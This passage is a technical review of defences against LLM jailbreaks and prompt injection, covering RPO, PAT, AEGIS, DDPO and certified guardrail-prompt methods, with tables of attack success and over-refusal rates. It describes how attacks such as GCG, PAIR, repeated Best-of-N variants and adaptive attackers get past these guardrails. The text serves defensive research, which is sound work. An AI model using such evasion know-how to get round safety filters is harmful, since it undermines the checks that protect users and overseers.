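Alternation can go in circles if the defender responds only to the latest attack. Suppose the attacker has two styles of attack and the defender has three prompts:

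| Prompt | Style 1 succeeds | Style 2 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| E | 5% | 60% |
| F | 50% | 5% |
| G | 15% | 15% |

The attacker uses style 2 against E. The defender's best reply is F, so the attacker returns to style 1 and the defender returns to E. The defender never tries G, which has the best worst case. A defender who remembers both styles and minimizes the higher of the two rates chooses G immediately.

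Defences also differ in what the optimizer produces. Some optimizers write an ordinary instruction, which people can read, question and edit. Others choose each token (a word fragment that the model reads) by its effect on the model. The resulting string usually looks like gibberish, but like an ordinary instruction, it works with any model that accepts text. Others produce a continuous embedding, which is a list of numbers inserted into the model's internal calculations. Nobody can read an embedding, and only someone who runs the model can use it.

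### Strings of defensive tokens

Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, optimized a string of 20 tokens that the developer adds after the user's message. Their method, Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO), trained the string on Llama-2-7B with 25 harmful requests and three kinds of attack: GCG, which uses the model's gradients, PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request, and a set of hand-written jailbreaks. The search had two parts:

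1. Every 50 steps, generate new GCG and PAIR attacks against the current string, leaving the hand-written ones unchanged. For each request, use the attack that makes a harmful answer most likely.
2. At every step, use gradients to find promising replacements for single tokens, test a sample of them, and keep the one that makes a refusal most likely.

RPO's objective has no term for harmless requests. Zhou and colleagues checked usefulness afterwards with MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The string lowered MT-Bench scores from 6.57 to 5.96 for Vicuna-13B and from 9.32 to 9.20 for GPT-4, and it lowered MMLU accuracy by at most two points. The researchers saw no unnecessary refusals, but neither benchmark focuses on harmless requests that look dangerous, which are the most likely to be refused unnecessarily.

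The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded before and after adding the string, on two benchmarks of harmful requests. The last column is the mean for four attacks that RPO had not trained on.

| Model | PAIR, JailbreakBench | PAIR, HarmBench | Four unseen attacks, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 82% → 16% | 50.3% → 32.5% | 43.0% → 31.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% → 0% | 9.4% → 5.0% | 4.2% → 2.0% |
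| GPT-3.5 | 76% → 6% | 36.3% → 29.4% | 21.1% → 18.0% |
| GPT-4 | 50% → 6% | 33.8% → 31.2% | 14.8% → 13.5% |

On GPT-4, the string reduced PAIR's success by 44 points on one benchmark but by less than three on HarmBench. HarmBench covers kinds of harm that the 25 training requests did not, which probably explains part of the difference. Unfamiliarity with the attack can't explain it, because PAIR was used in training. The protection against GCG carried over better, with GCG's success on GPT-4 falling from 22.3% to 9.0% on HarmBench. Training on an attack didn't guarantee protection against it. The hand-written jailbreaks were also used in training, yet they still succeeded 70% of the time on Vicuna-13B, down from 79%. Rephrasing the user's message reduced their success to 15%.

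Zhou and colleagues also give a theoretical guarantee for unseen attackers. They sensibly write that protection may weaken if the new attacker is stronger than the one in training, but their formula implies the opposite. For new requests, it adds $n\,p_{\zeta,\tau}$ to the guaranteed fall in attack success, where $n$ is the number of sampled requests and $p_{\zeta,\tau}$ is the probability that the new attacker is stronger. With 25 requests and a probability of 0.1, the added term is 2.5, so the guaranteed fall would be more than 200 percentage points. Attack success can't fall by more than 100 percentage points, so the guarantee can't be right as printed.

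Prompt Adversarial Tuning (PAT) adds a 15-token defence string before the user's message. In *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*, Mo, Wang and colleagues (2024) updated this string and an attack string in turn, using the same kind of gradient search as GCG. They trained on 25 harmful requests and drew harmless ones from a pool of 100 web-search questions. They optimized the defence string to make refusals likely on the attacked requests and the reference answers likely on the harmless ones, with a weight $\alpha$ between the two goals as in the minimax objective. Lowering $\alpha$ made the model more robust but less useful.

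Mo and colleagues tested PAT against attackers who did not know about the defence and against attackers who had access to the defence and the model's parameters. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. Only GCG resembles the attack used in training.

| Attack | Vicuna-7B: no defence | PAT, hidden | PAT, known | Llama-2-7B: no defence | PAT, hidden | PAT, known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
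| GCG | 92% | 1% | 23% | 36% | 0% | 12% |
| AutoDAN | 72% | 5% | 37% | 20% | 2% | 9% |
| PAIR | 79% | 1% | 21% | 60% | 1% | 15% |
| TAP | 55% | 2% | 18% | 47% | 1% | 13% |

PAT seems to generalize very well to unseen attacks when the defence is hidden from the attacker. Once the attacker knows about it, the average attack success rate rises from about 2% to 25% on Vicuna and from 1% to 12% on Llama-2, still far below the rates without any defence. Mo and colleagues consider the hidden setting more realistic because a company can keep its prefix secret. But an attacker can adapt by watching the responses, without seeing the prefix.

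PAT barely changed the usefulness scores of Vicuna and Llama-2. On MMLU, Vicuna went from 51.2 to 50.9 and Llama-2 from 50.5 to 50.2. Closed models' scores fell a little more, with GPT-3.5 dropping from 64.6 to 60.8.

Later tests were much less favourable to both methods. *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested them on five models with nine kinds of harmful input, including plain requests. It also measured how often the models helpfully answered 500 harmless requests that sound harmful, such as a request for help apologising after "bombing" a test.

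| Model | No defence: attacks succeed | Harmless answered | PAT: attacks succeed | Harmless answered | RPO: attacks succeed | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 6.8% | 94.5% | 5.7% | 75.8% | 2.6% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 59.5% | 91.5% | 62.1% | 86.8% | 58.0% | 97.6% |
| Vicuna-13B | 35.4% | 90.9% | 21.3% | 79.0% | 3.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 9.6% | 69.4% | 8.7% | 68.4% | 3.5% | 70.0% |
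| OpenChat-7B | 71.2% | 96.5% | 69.3% | 96.2% | 71.4% | 89.2% |

On DeepSeek and OpenChat, which had the weakest safety training, neither string made much difference. On Vicuna, RPO stopped nearly all attacks, but the model then answered only 11.8% of the harmless requests. Counting only successful attacks would make this defence look excellent because it would miss those refusals.

Obidov and colleagues tested these methods against their own and got very different results from the original ones. They found that RPO cut Vicuna-13B's MMLU accuracy from 54.7% to 26.0%, about the level of guessing, while Zhou and colleagues found a drop of one point. The gap is too large to be noise. The string or its position in the prompt may have differed, so the retest doesn't show that every RPO string is this harmful, but it suggests that the method's good results depend on details that another team can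 easily get wrong.

### Readable instructions that evolve with the attacks

*AEGIS* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) applies the alternating procedure to ordinary instructions. Its goal is to protect an essay-grading language model from prompt injection, which here means text in a student's essay intended to manipulate the grade. The model uses a detection prompt to check whether an essay contains such text.

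In each round, AEGIS first improves the attack against the best current detection prompt, then improves the detection prompt against the best new attack. Both sides revise their text with a variant of ProTeGi. The defender gets separate criticism for missed attacks and false alarms, and its score weights the two error rates equally. AEGIS also stores earlier criticism to avoid repeating the same advice.

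Liu and colleagues trained on 50 essays written by a GPT model and tested on 143 real student submissions with injected instructions and 100 without. The results are averages over three runs with GPT-4.1-mini.

| Detection prompt | Attacks caught | Harmless essays passed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 8% | 99% |
| After round 1 | 68% | 91% |
| After round 4 | 78% | 89% |
| After round 8 | 84% | 88–89% |
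| Hand-written prompt | 64% | 91% |

Most of the gain came in the first round. Discrimination, measured by $d'$, rose from about 0.9 to 2.2 over the eight rounds, compared with 1.7 for the hand-written prompt. AEGIS therefore did more than make the model raise alarms more often.

Part of the change was still a shift in the threshold, because the later prompts tell the model to report an injection whenever it is unsure. In a course where 50 of 1,000 essays contained an attack, the final prompt would catch about 42 of them but also flag about 114 honest students.

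The student attacks were not in training, so the result is decent evidence that the defense generalizes to attacks people write. Liu and colleagues also trained a defender against a fixed set of attacks, and it caught fewer of the student attacks than the defender trained against an evolving attacker. AEGIS trains against only one attack at a time, so the attacker and defender could in principle keep returning to earlier strategies. With GPT-4.1-mini, the share of attacks caught never fell by more than one percentage point between rounds, but in a separate run with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite it dropped from 85% to 78% in the second round before rising again.

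The final prompt didn't work equally well on other models. Unchanged, it caught 98% of attacks with Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 39% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 15% with GPT-4.1-nano. When Liu and colleagues ran AEGIS on Flash-Lite itself, four rounds produced a prompt that caught 89% of attacks, but the model then passed only 81% of harmless essays. A developer who changes models should therefore repeat both the optimization and the test.

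### Defences that change with the input

A fixed string or instruction has to work for every request. *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin, 2025) instead trains a small language model to rewrite each request before the main model sees it. The rewriter first learns to turn disguised harmful requests back into plain ones. Reinforcement learning then rewards it when the main model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones well.

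The rewriter also keeps learning during use. If the main model refuses a request, the system assumes that the request was harmful and updates the rewriter to make such refusals more likely. It also replays old harmful and harmless examples so that the rewriter doesn't forget them. Since an attacker tends to send many similar requests in a row, the updates could push the rewriter too far in one direction. The system therefore splits each new gradient into a part $g^{\parallel}$ that points the same way as recent gradients and a remainder $g^{\perp}$, and uses

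$$g' = \lambda g^{\parallel} + g^{\perp},$$

with $\lambda$ at 0.01. Without this damping, attack success on Llama 3 was 10.9 points higher.

Kaneko and colleagues excluded the attack they were testing from the rewriter's initial training. The table gives the mean success rate over four attacks for GPT-4o-mini and five for the other models, as judged by the safety classifier Llama Guard.

| Main model | No defence | Rewriter without updates | Rewriter with updates |
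|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.8% | 42.8% | 27.5% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 84.4% | 53.6% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.2% | 55.0% | 32.4% |

The middle column is the better measure of generalization to an unseen attack. The last column measures performance after some exposure, because with updates switched on, the rewriter kept learning throughout the test and had seen many examples of the new attack by the end. Roughly three in ten attacks still succeeded.

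The rewriter updates only after the main model refuses a request, so it learns nothing from attacks that succeed. If the main model wrongly refuses a harmless request, the update reinforces the mistake. An attacker might provoke such refusals on purpose, much as corrupted feedback can mislead an ordinary prompt optimizer.

Kaneko and colleagues measured perplexity against reference answers, where lower is better. It fell from 6.8 to 5.9 for GPT-4o-mini and from 7.2 to 6.3 for OLMo 2, which suggests that ordinary answers did not get worse on average. However, they didn't report how often the system refused harmless requests, and average perplexity could easily miss a small rise in those refusals.

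Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization (DDPO), which Obidov and colleagues compared with RPO and PAT, works inside the model. It first finds the layer where the hidden states of harmful and harmless requests differ most. A small neural network reads the hidden state of the request's last token at that layer and produces one embedding, which DDPO inserts before the next layer. Training changes only this network, which learns to produce embeddings that lead the model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones helpfully.

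| Model | Attacks succeed: no defence | Fixed embedding | DDPO | Harmless answered: no defence → DDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 6.8% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 94.5% → 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 59.5% | 22.9% | 0.4% | 91.5% → 94.6% |
| Vicuna-13B | 35.4% | 47.2% | 0.7% | 90.9% → 95.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 9.6% | 9.5% | 1.4% | 69.4% → 93.2% |
| OpenChat-7B | 71.2% | 79.3% | 1.0% | 96.5% → 95.6% |

Averaged over the five models, DDPO made fewer errors of both kinds than any other defence Obidov and colleagues tested, although RPO answered more harmless requests on DeepSeek and PAT answered slightly more on OpenChat. A fixed embedding, trained on the same data and inserted at the same layer, left three of the five models more vulnerable than they were with no defence, which shows that adapting to the request is essential.

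DDPO has no attacker in its training loop. It was trained on 50 fixed examples of GCG attacks and hand-written jailbreaks, and the test added seven other kinds of harmful input: plain harmful requests, five attacks that use gradients to choose tokens, as GCG does, and PAIR. PAIR is the most informative of the seven because it works quite differently. Its success rate fell from 97.1% to 4.4% on OpenChat and from 73.4% to 3.5% on Vicuna, so DDPO generalized beyond attacks that closely resemble its training examples.

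Obidov and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the model's weights, but they don't report any attack optimized against the model with DDPO in place. PAT also looked nearly perfect before Mo and colleagues tested it against attacks optimized with the defense in place.

### Why known attacks give an optimistic estimate

Let $R(p)$ be the true worst-case loss of prompt $p$ on harmful requests, and $\hat{R}(p)$ the loss under the attacks that a search actually finds. The search covers only some of the inputs the attacker could reach, so $\hat{R}(p)$ can't exceed $R(p)$, apart from sampling error. Now let $\hat{p}$ be the prompt with the lowest measured loss and $p^*$ the one with the lowest true loss. Then

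$$\hat{R}(\hat{p}) \;\le\; \hat{R}(p^*) \;\le\; R(p^*) \;\le\; R(\hat{p}).$$

The winning prompt's measured loss is therefore no higher than the lowest true worst-case loss among the candidates, and its own true worst-case loss is no lower than that value. More test requests reduce sampling error but don't close the gap between measured and true loss, because it comes from attacks that nobody tried.

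The gap can even lead the optimizer to choose the prompt that is least safe in the worst case. Suppose the search never finds a third style of attack, which succeeds 30% of the time against prompts E and F but 70% against G. The optimizer still chooses G and reports a worst case of 15%, but G's true worst case is 70%, compared with 60% for E and 50% for F.

AEGIS shows how much the attacker matters. The hand-written detection prompt caught 64% of the student attacks, but AEGIS's last-round attack got past that prompt every time and earned full marks. Liu and colleagues don't report how well this attack worked against the final AEGIS prompt, which would have been a harder test than the student essays. The repeated attempts on guardrail prompts showed that even random variation can reveal a large gap.

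*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that adaptive attackers could defeat 12 published defences, including RPO, succeeding more than 90% of the time against most of them. *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues, 2026) showed that ordinary prompt optimizers can also search for inputs that produce harmful answers, so tests with a fixed set of harmful requests may understate the risk.

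## Prompt selection under a limit on the failure rate

A fixed set of attacks can't show what an adaptive attacker would achieve. It can support a narrower claim, that a prompt's failure rate on attacks of the same kind is probably below a stated limit. Some methods build this claim into prompt selection. They look for

$$\max_{p}\; U(p) \quad\text{subject to}\quad R(p) \le \alpha,$$

where $U$ measures usefulness, such as the benign pass rate, $R$ is the failure rate on dangerous inputs, and $\alpha$ is the cap.

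In the running example, a 10% cap on hazardous failures admits prompt B and excludes A and D, whatever their scores on ordinary requests.

A cap can also select a prompt that no weighting of the two failure rates would. In the earlier example, prompt Z fails on 35% of harmful requests and 35% of harmless ones. A 40% cap on harmful answers rules out X, which answers 50% of harmful requests, and Z is then better than Y because it refuses fewer harmless requests.

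Nobody knows $R(p)$. A developer sees only the failure rate on a sample, which may be low by luck, so the sample rate has to be below the cap by some margin.

### Prompt Risk Control

Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Risk Control*, brought this kind of guarantee to prompts. Their method starts from a fixed list of candidates. It computes an upper confidence bound on each candidate's risk and returns the set $\hat{P}$ of prompts whose bounds are below the cap. The guarantee is

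$$\Pr\big(R(p) \le \alpha \;\text{ for every } p \in \hat{P}\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The probability refers to the random draw of validation examples. With $\delta$ at 5%, at most one in 20 runs of the procedure on fresh data would return a set containing any prompt that exceeds the cap. The developer then picks the most useful prompt in $\hat{P}$, and can reuse the same data for this choice because the guarantee covers the whole set.

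The risk can be a mean, CVaR, or the value at risk (VaR), which is the loss that a stated share of responses do not exceed. It can also be the Gini coefficient, which measures how unevenly losses fall across users.

In the main experiment, Zollo and colleagues chose among 20 system prompts for the chatbot model Flan-T5-XXL, using 3,500 user queries. One model scored how helpful each response was and another scored its toxicity from 0 to 1. They required, with 95% confidence, that at least 92.5% of responses have a toxicity of at most 0.05. On new queries, the prompt with the best average helpfulness did not meet this requirement, but the most helpful prompt in the certified set did.

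A user in the test data asked how to sabotage a roller coaster so that everyone dies. The model suggested a bomb when given the most helpful prompt but refused when given the certified prompt. Neither prompt mentions safety, and they differ only in which friendly qualities they ask for, so it would have been hard to tell which was safer by reading them.

The requirement still puts no limit on the worst 7.5% of responses. The toxicity model also scores each response without the user's request, so it may rate a polite offer to help with a crime as harmless. In one example from Zollo and colleagues, a user asks how to poison a large water supply, and the language model's response is an offer to help and a question about what kind of poisoning the user has in mind.

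Limits further into the tail need more data. The simplest bound on a whole loss distribution treats an extra fraction

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta')}{2n}}$$

of responses as if they had the highest possible loss, where $\delta'$ is the error allowed for each prompt. With 3,500 queries and a 5% error shared among 20 prompts, $\varepsilon$ is about 2.9%. This bound therefore gives no information about the worst 1% of responses, and it would take about 30,000 queries before it did. Zollo and colleagues used a sharper bound for the chatbot, which needs fewer, but no method can say much about a tail that the sample barely contains.

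An extension of the method handles a change in the mix of inputs. The developer needs scored examples from the old distribution and unscored inputs from the new one. A classifier trained to tell the two apart provides an estimate of how many times more common each input is in the new data. The method keeps each old example with a probability proportional to this estimated ratio, computes the bound on the examples it kept, and loosens the bound to allow for errors in the estimate.

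Zollo and colleagues tried this on a shift from ordinary queries to questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers. The bound on median toxicity from the ordinary data was 0.00078, but the measured median was 0.00083, so the bound failed. The adjusted bound, 0.0154, held but was about 19 times the measured value. A bound on the median also doesn't limit how toxic the worse half of responses can be, so this is a test of the statistics more than a useful safety guarantee. The method assumes that the same input has the same distribution of scores before and after the shift, and it can't cover a kind of attack that nobody has sampled.

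### How many attacks a guarantee needs

When each attack either succeeds or fails, the Clopper–Pearson bound gives an upper limit on the true miss rate. Suppose a guardrail misses $k$ of $m$ attacks. The bound $u$ is the rate at which a result this good or better would have only a probability $\delta'$:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{m}{j}u^{j}(1-u)^{m-j} = \delta'.$$

With no misses at all, this reduces to $(1-u)^m = \delta'$.

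Testing many prompts gives luck more chances. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error among them, so for 20 candidates and 90% confidence, each bound may be wrong with a probability of only $0.10/20 = 0.5\%$. The chance that any of the 20 is wrong is then at most 10%, even if their results are correlated. A prompt that misses nothing passes a cap $\alpha$ if

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(20/0.10)}{-\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

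For a 10% cap this is 51 attacks, and for a 0.1% cap it is 5,296.

| Cap on missed attacks | 1 candidate | 20 candidates | 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 51 | 88 |
| 1% | 230 | 528 | 917 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 5,296 | 9,206 |

Testing 1,000 candidate prompts instead of 20 less than doubles the number of attacks needed, but making the cap on the failure rate ten times as strict multiplies it by about ten. If 1% of traffic is hazardous, a random sample would need about 5,100 requests to include 51 hazardous ones and about 530,000 to include 5,296. In practice a developer would collect attacks deliberately, and the guarantee would then apply to attacks like those collected.

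These minimums assume that a prompt has no misses. In the running example, B misses five of 100 hazardous requests. With 20 candidates, the upper bound on its failure rate is 13.5%, so B fails a 10% cap even though its true rate is 5%. B would just pass with 12 misses in 240 requests, which is the same observed rate.

A developer can avoid the correction by choosing a single candidate on separate development data and testing only that one. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) does this when deciding which answers to math problems to accept. This reduces the minimum for a 10% cap from 51 examples to 22, but if the chosen candidate fails, testing the runner-up on the same data would bring back the problem that the correction solves.

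### CPS: search first, then certify

Jawad and colleagues developed two methods for selecting guardrail prompts, which aim to maximize the benign pass rate while keeping the missed-attack rate within a cap. Many guardrails that use a language model as a judge return only "block" or "allow", with no score threshold to adjust, so developers control them mainly by changing the prompt.

Certified Prompt Search (CPS) keeps the search and the test on separate data:

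1. Split the labelled examples at random, with 20% for training, 60% for certification and 20% for a final test. For BIPIA, the benchmark of instructions hidden in outside content, the three parts contain 301, 903 and 294 attacks, and about as many benign inputs.
2. Draw 20 random samples from the training data and run GEPA on each. This produces 20 candidate prompts without touching the certification data.
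3. Count each candidate's misses on the certification attacks and compute its Clopper–Pearson bound with the Bonferroni correction.
4. Discard every prompt whose bound exceeds the cap. Return the remaining prompt with the highest benign pass rate on the certification data, or nothing if none remains.

With 903 certification attacks, a prompt can miss about 7% and still pass a 10% cap. Deepset, a smaller benchmark of direct attacks, has 149, and a prompt fails if it misses more than five of them (3.4%).

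The benign pass rate also has a guarantee, but it is loose. On BIPIA, the published formula gives a pass rate for the returned prompt within about 12 percentage points of the best certified prompt's, with an additional 10% chance of error.

### CRISP: using the certification data during the search

CPS can only accept or reject the prompts it already has, so it returns nothing if all 20 miss too many attacks. Writing new prompts in response to the certification results would invalidate the bounds, because a search repeatedly tested on the same held-out attacks can fit its prompts to them, much as an optimizer overfits a validation set.

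CRISP, the other method from Jawad and colleagues, lets the search use the certification data but restricts the information it gets from them. It starts with the seed prompt and runs for up to 20 rounds. In each round, it takes the certified prompt with the highest benign pass rate on the training data and asks a language model to revise it to allow more harmless inputs. It also takes the uncertified prompt that misses the fewest attacks in the training data and asks for a version that blocks more. Each request includes a few training examples of errors to fix and correct decisions to preserve.

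Every new prompt then goes through a procedure called Guess-and-Check:

1. Compute an upper bound on the miss rate from the training attacks. If it is above the cap, leave the prompt uncertified without consulting the certification attacks.
2. Otherwise, compute the bound from the certification attacks. If the training bound is the higher of the two, report the training bound. The search then learns only that the check succeeded.
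3. If the training bound is not higher, report the miss rate on the certification attacks, rounded down to a coarse grid, plus a safety margin. Record a failed check.

Each check uses up some of the permitted error. If the total permitted is 10%, the first check can have a 3.7% chance of being wrong. If no earlier check fails, the eleventh can have only a 0.03% chance, far less than the 0.5% that CPS allows for each of its candidates. Failed checks reveal more, so they use up the permitted error faster, and eventually the search has to stop.

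The guarantee still holds because it covers every prompt that the search might test. For given training data and random choices by the rewriting model, each later prompt depends only on the outcomes of earlier checks, so all the possible prompts could be written out in advance as a tree. The certification data only determine which branch the search follows. Jawad and colleagues prove that the permitted errors over the whole tree add up to no more than 10%, so the bounds hold whichever branch the search takes.

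The training bound makes CRISP strict when there are few training attacks. Deepset has 58, so from the fifth check onwards even a prompt that missed none of them would have a training bound above 10%. Under a 10% cap, CRISP could therefore certify a prompt only in the first four checks.

### Results on guardrails

The table gives results on the BIPIA test data, which neither the search nor the certification used. Each pair of figures gives the share of attacks missed and the share of benign inputs passed.

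| Prompt | gpt-4o-mini: missed | gpt-4o-mini: benign passed | gpt-5.4-mini: missed | gpt-5.4-mini: benign passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 60% | 90% | 38% | 93% |
| GEPA | 33% | 90% | 40% | 95% |
| MIPROv2 | 37% | 88% | 21% | 88% |
| ProTeGi | 19% | 80% | 15% | 78% |
| CPS, 10% cap | 6% | 84% | none certified | |
| CPS, 20% cap | 12% | 86% | none certified | |
| CPS, 30% cap | 25% | 88% | 17% | 86% |
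| CRISP, 10% cap | 2% | 58% | 1% | 78% |
| CRISP, 20% cap | 11% | 86% | 14% | 85% |
| CRISP, 30% cap | 20% | 86% | 18% | 89% |

Every certified prompt stayed under its cap. The ordinary optimizers' miss rates ranged from 15% to 40%. With gpt-5.4-mini, CRISP's prompt for the 20% cap missed slightly fewer attacks than ProTeGi's prompt, and its pass rate on benign inputs was seven percentage points higher.

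CPS certified no prompt in four of 12 settings: BIPIA with gpt-5.4-mini under the 10% and 20% caps, and Deepset with both models under the 10% cap. CRISP certified a prompt in all 12, but it isn't always the better choice. With gpt-4o-mini and a 10% cap, CPS's prompt let through 84% of harmless inputs, compared with 58% for CRISP's. In traffic with 9,900 harmless inputs and 100 attacks, CRISP's prompt would stop four more attacks than CPS's but block about 2,570 more harmless inputs.

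It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the cap. Attacks made up half of the BIPIA training data, so GEPA's average score already gave them half the weight. With gpt-4o-mini, the mean of the attack-catch rate and the benign pass rate is 78.5% for the single GEPA run and 89% for the prompt that CPS chose under the 10% cap, so the CPS prompt was better even on the ordinary average. CPS chose it from 20 GEPA runs, using 1,800 additional labelled examples. Picking the prompt with the best average from the same pool with the same data might have produced much of the gain, though without any assurance about missed attacks.

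On the two tasks that screen a model's outputs, where Jawad and colleagues capped the failure rate at 30%, the certified prompts had no clear advantage. For leaks of a confidential system prompt, CPS missed 21% and ProTeGi missed 15%, and both passed 78% of benign responses. For disclosures of private information, CPS missed 15% and MIPROv2 missed 13%, and both passed 97% of benign responses. All three ordinary optimizers happened to meet the cap on both tasks. Certification provided evidence that a prompt would meet the cap, but it did not improve the measured rates.

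A single split of the data can't show whether a 90% guarantee holds 90% of the time. Jawad and colleagues therefore made 50 new splits of BIPIA and reran CRISP on each with gpt-4o-mini. CRISP certified a prompt in 49 splits under the 20% cap and in all 50 under the 30% cap. Every certified prompt met its cap on the test data. The average miss rates were 9% and 15%, about half the caps. These results are good evidence that the procedure is sound on this benchmark, although the splits share many examples. The low miss rates also show that CRISP is conservative, and a less conservative method could probably pass more harmless inputs under the same caps.

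Most of the benefit comes in the early rounds. In a longer run under the 20% cap with gpt-5.4-mini, one rewrite was enough to produce a certified prompt, but it passed only 50% of benign inputs. After ten rounds, the chosen prompt passed 83%, and another 30 rounds didn't change the choice.

### Repeated attempts

The cap applies to one try per attack. If each try has an independent chance $p$ of getting through, then, as *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) notes, an attacker with $K$ tries succeeds with probability

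$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

A 2% miss rate, which is what CRISP's prompt achieved with gpt-4o-mini, would become 87% after 100 tries.

Jawad and colleagues ran their Best-of-N test on 30 attacks from BIPIA. They made many variants of each attack by scrambling letters, changing capitals, adding harmless text or moving the hidden instruction, and sent the same variants to every guardrail. GEPA's prompt missed 80% of attacks after 100 tries. With CRISP's prompt for the 10% cap, the miss rate stayed at or below 7%.

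So the tries were far from independent. CRISP's prompt apparently blocked nearly every variant of most attacks, as a guardrail should. But 7% is only two of the 30 attacks, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 20%.

Strictness may also explain part of the gap. CRISP's prompt passed 58% of benign inputs, compared with 90% for GEPA's, and a filter that blocks 42% of harmless text will also block many disguised attacks. The signal detection model from the first section gives a rough estimate of this effect on single tries. If GEPA's prompt kept its discrimination but became strict enough to pass only 58% of benign inputs, its missed attacks would fall from 33% to about 6%. CRISP's prompt missed 2%, so it seems to discriminate better too, but strictness alone would produce most of the single-try difference. Repeating the 100-try test with CRISP's prompt for the 20% cap, which passed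 86% of benign inputs, would be a much fairer comparison with GEPA.

The same single-try rate can lead to very different results. If 2% of attacks always pass and the rest never do, the success rate is still 2% after any number of tries. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model the cases in between. They give each harmful request its own chance of success per try, drawn from a Beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$. For many tries $N$, the share of requests on which the attacker succeeds is approximately

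$$1 - \frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,N^{-a},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 4.9$, the average chance per try is again 2%, but the success rate after 100 tries is about 27%.

Feng and colleagues fitted this model to 100 tries per request and predicted the success rate after 1,000. Their predictions were off by 1.7 points on average, compared with 12.0 for a method that applied the independent-try formula to each request's observed rate. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text succeeded less often than a trained attack model on one try, but more often by the fifteenth. Similarly, the prompt that is safest against a single try may not be the safest against repeated tries.

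A developer could certify repeated attempts directly by counting an attack as missed if any of 100 variants gets through, then applying the Clopper–Pearson bound to that count. With 20 candidates and a 10% cap, the test would still need at least 51 attacks, or 5,100 model calls per candidate. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) offers a related guarantee for models that sample their answers, on how many responses a model can give to a request before one is unsafe. Both guarantees depend on how the attempts are generated. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that near-duplicates, independent variations and adaptive attacks produce different success curves, so a certificate for scrambled letters is little evidence of safety against an attacker who rewrites the request after each refusal.

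### Changed attack mixes and adaptive attackers

A capped miss rate is an average over attacks. If one type of attack makes up 5% of the certification attacks, a prompt can miss every attack of that type and still meet a 10% cap, provided it does well on the others.

The remedy is to apply the cap to each type separately. With 20 candidates and a 10% cap, this takes at least 51 examples of every type, or 255 for five types. The bounds need no further correction for the number of types, because a prompt that exceeds the cap on some type can pass only if the bound for that type is wrong. This would turn the worst-group objective into a guarantee using a modest number of examples.

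Miss rates can differ widely between types of attack. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to detect attacks and set its threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless direct messages. At that threshold, it missed 8% of jailbreaks, 31% of direct injections, and 81% of instructions that were hidden in documents and made the model do something else, such as translate or encode its output. If nine in ten attacks were jailbreaks and the rest were these hidden instructions, the average miss rate would be about 15%. With the proportions reversed, it would be about 74%. A valid certificate that the miss rate is below 20% on the first mix would therefore not hold for the second.

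Guarantees of this kind fail in practice when the data change. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, certified rules for when a model should withhold an answer, then tested them on other datasets where the model's overall error rate exceeded the cap. The rules failed to keep errors within the cap in 14 of 16 cases.

*Available Guardrails* (2026) studies systems that act only on the inputs they accept. When the share of out-of-scope queries rose to 30%, the old rule's precision fell to 75.3%. Reweighting the data to match the exact new proportions restored precision to 93.5%, but the system then accepted only 45.5% of queries. Reweighting doesn't work if the inputs look the same and only the correct decisions have changed, as when an innocent phrase becomes code for something dangerous.

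Replacing the model can also invalidate a certificate, because the same prompt may miss a different share of attacks with the new model. The developer should then certify again, using fresh attacks if the old results influenced the new prompt.

None of these guarantees covers an attacker who adapts, as Jawad and colleagues state. The bound assumes that future attacks come from the same distribution as the certification attacks, but an adaptive attacker searches for attacks that work. Their guardrail always gives the same answer to the same input, so an attacker who finds one input that gets through can reuse it and succeed every time, even if the prompt's certified miss rate is 2%. A developer could run a minimax search and certify the final prompt on new attacks from the same automated attacker. That would be a harder and more informative test, but the bound would hold only for that attacker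 and its budget.
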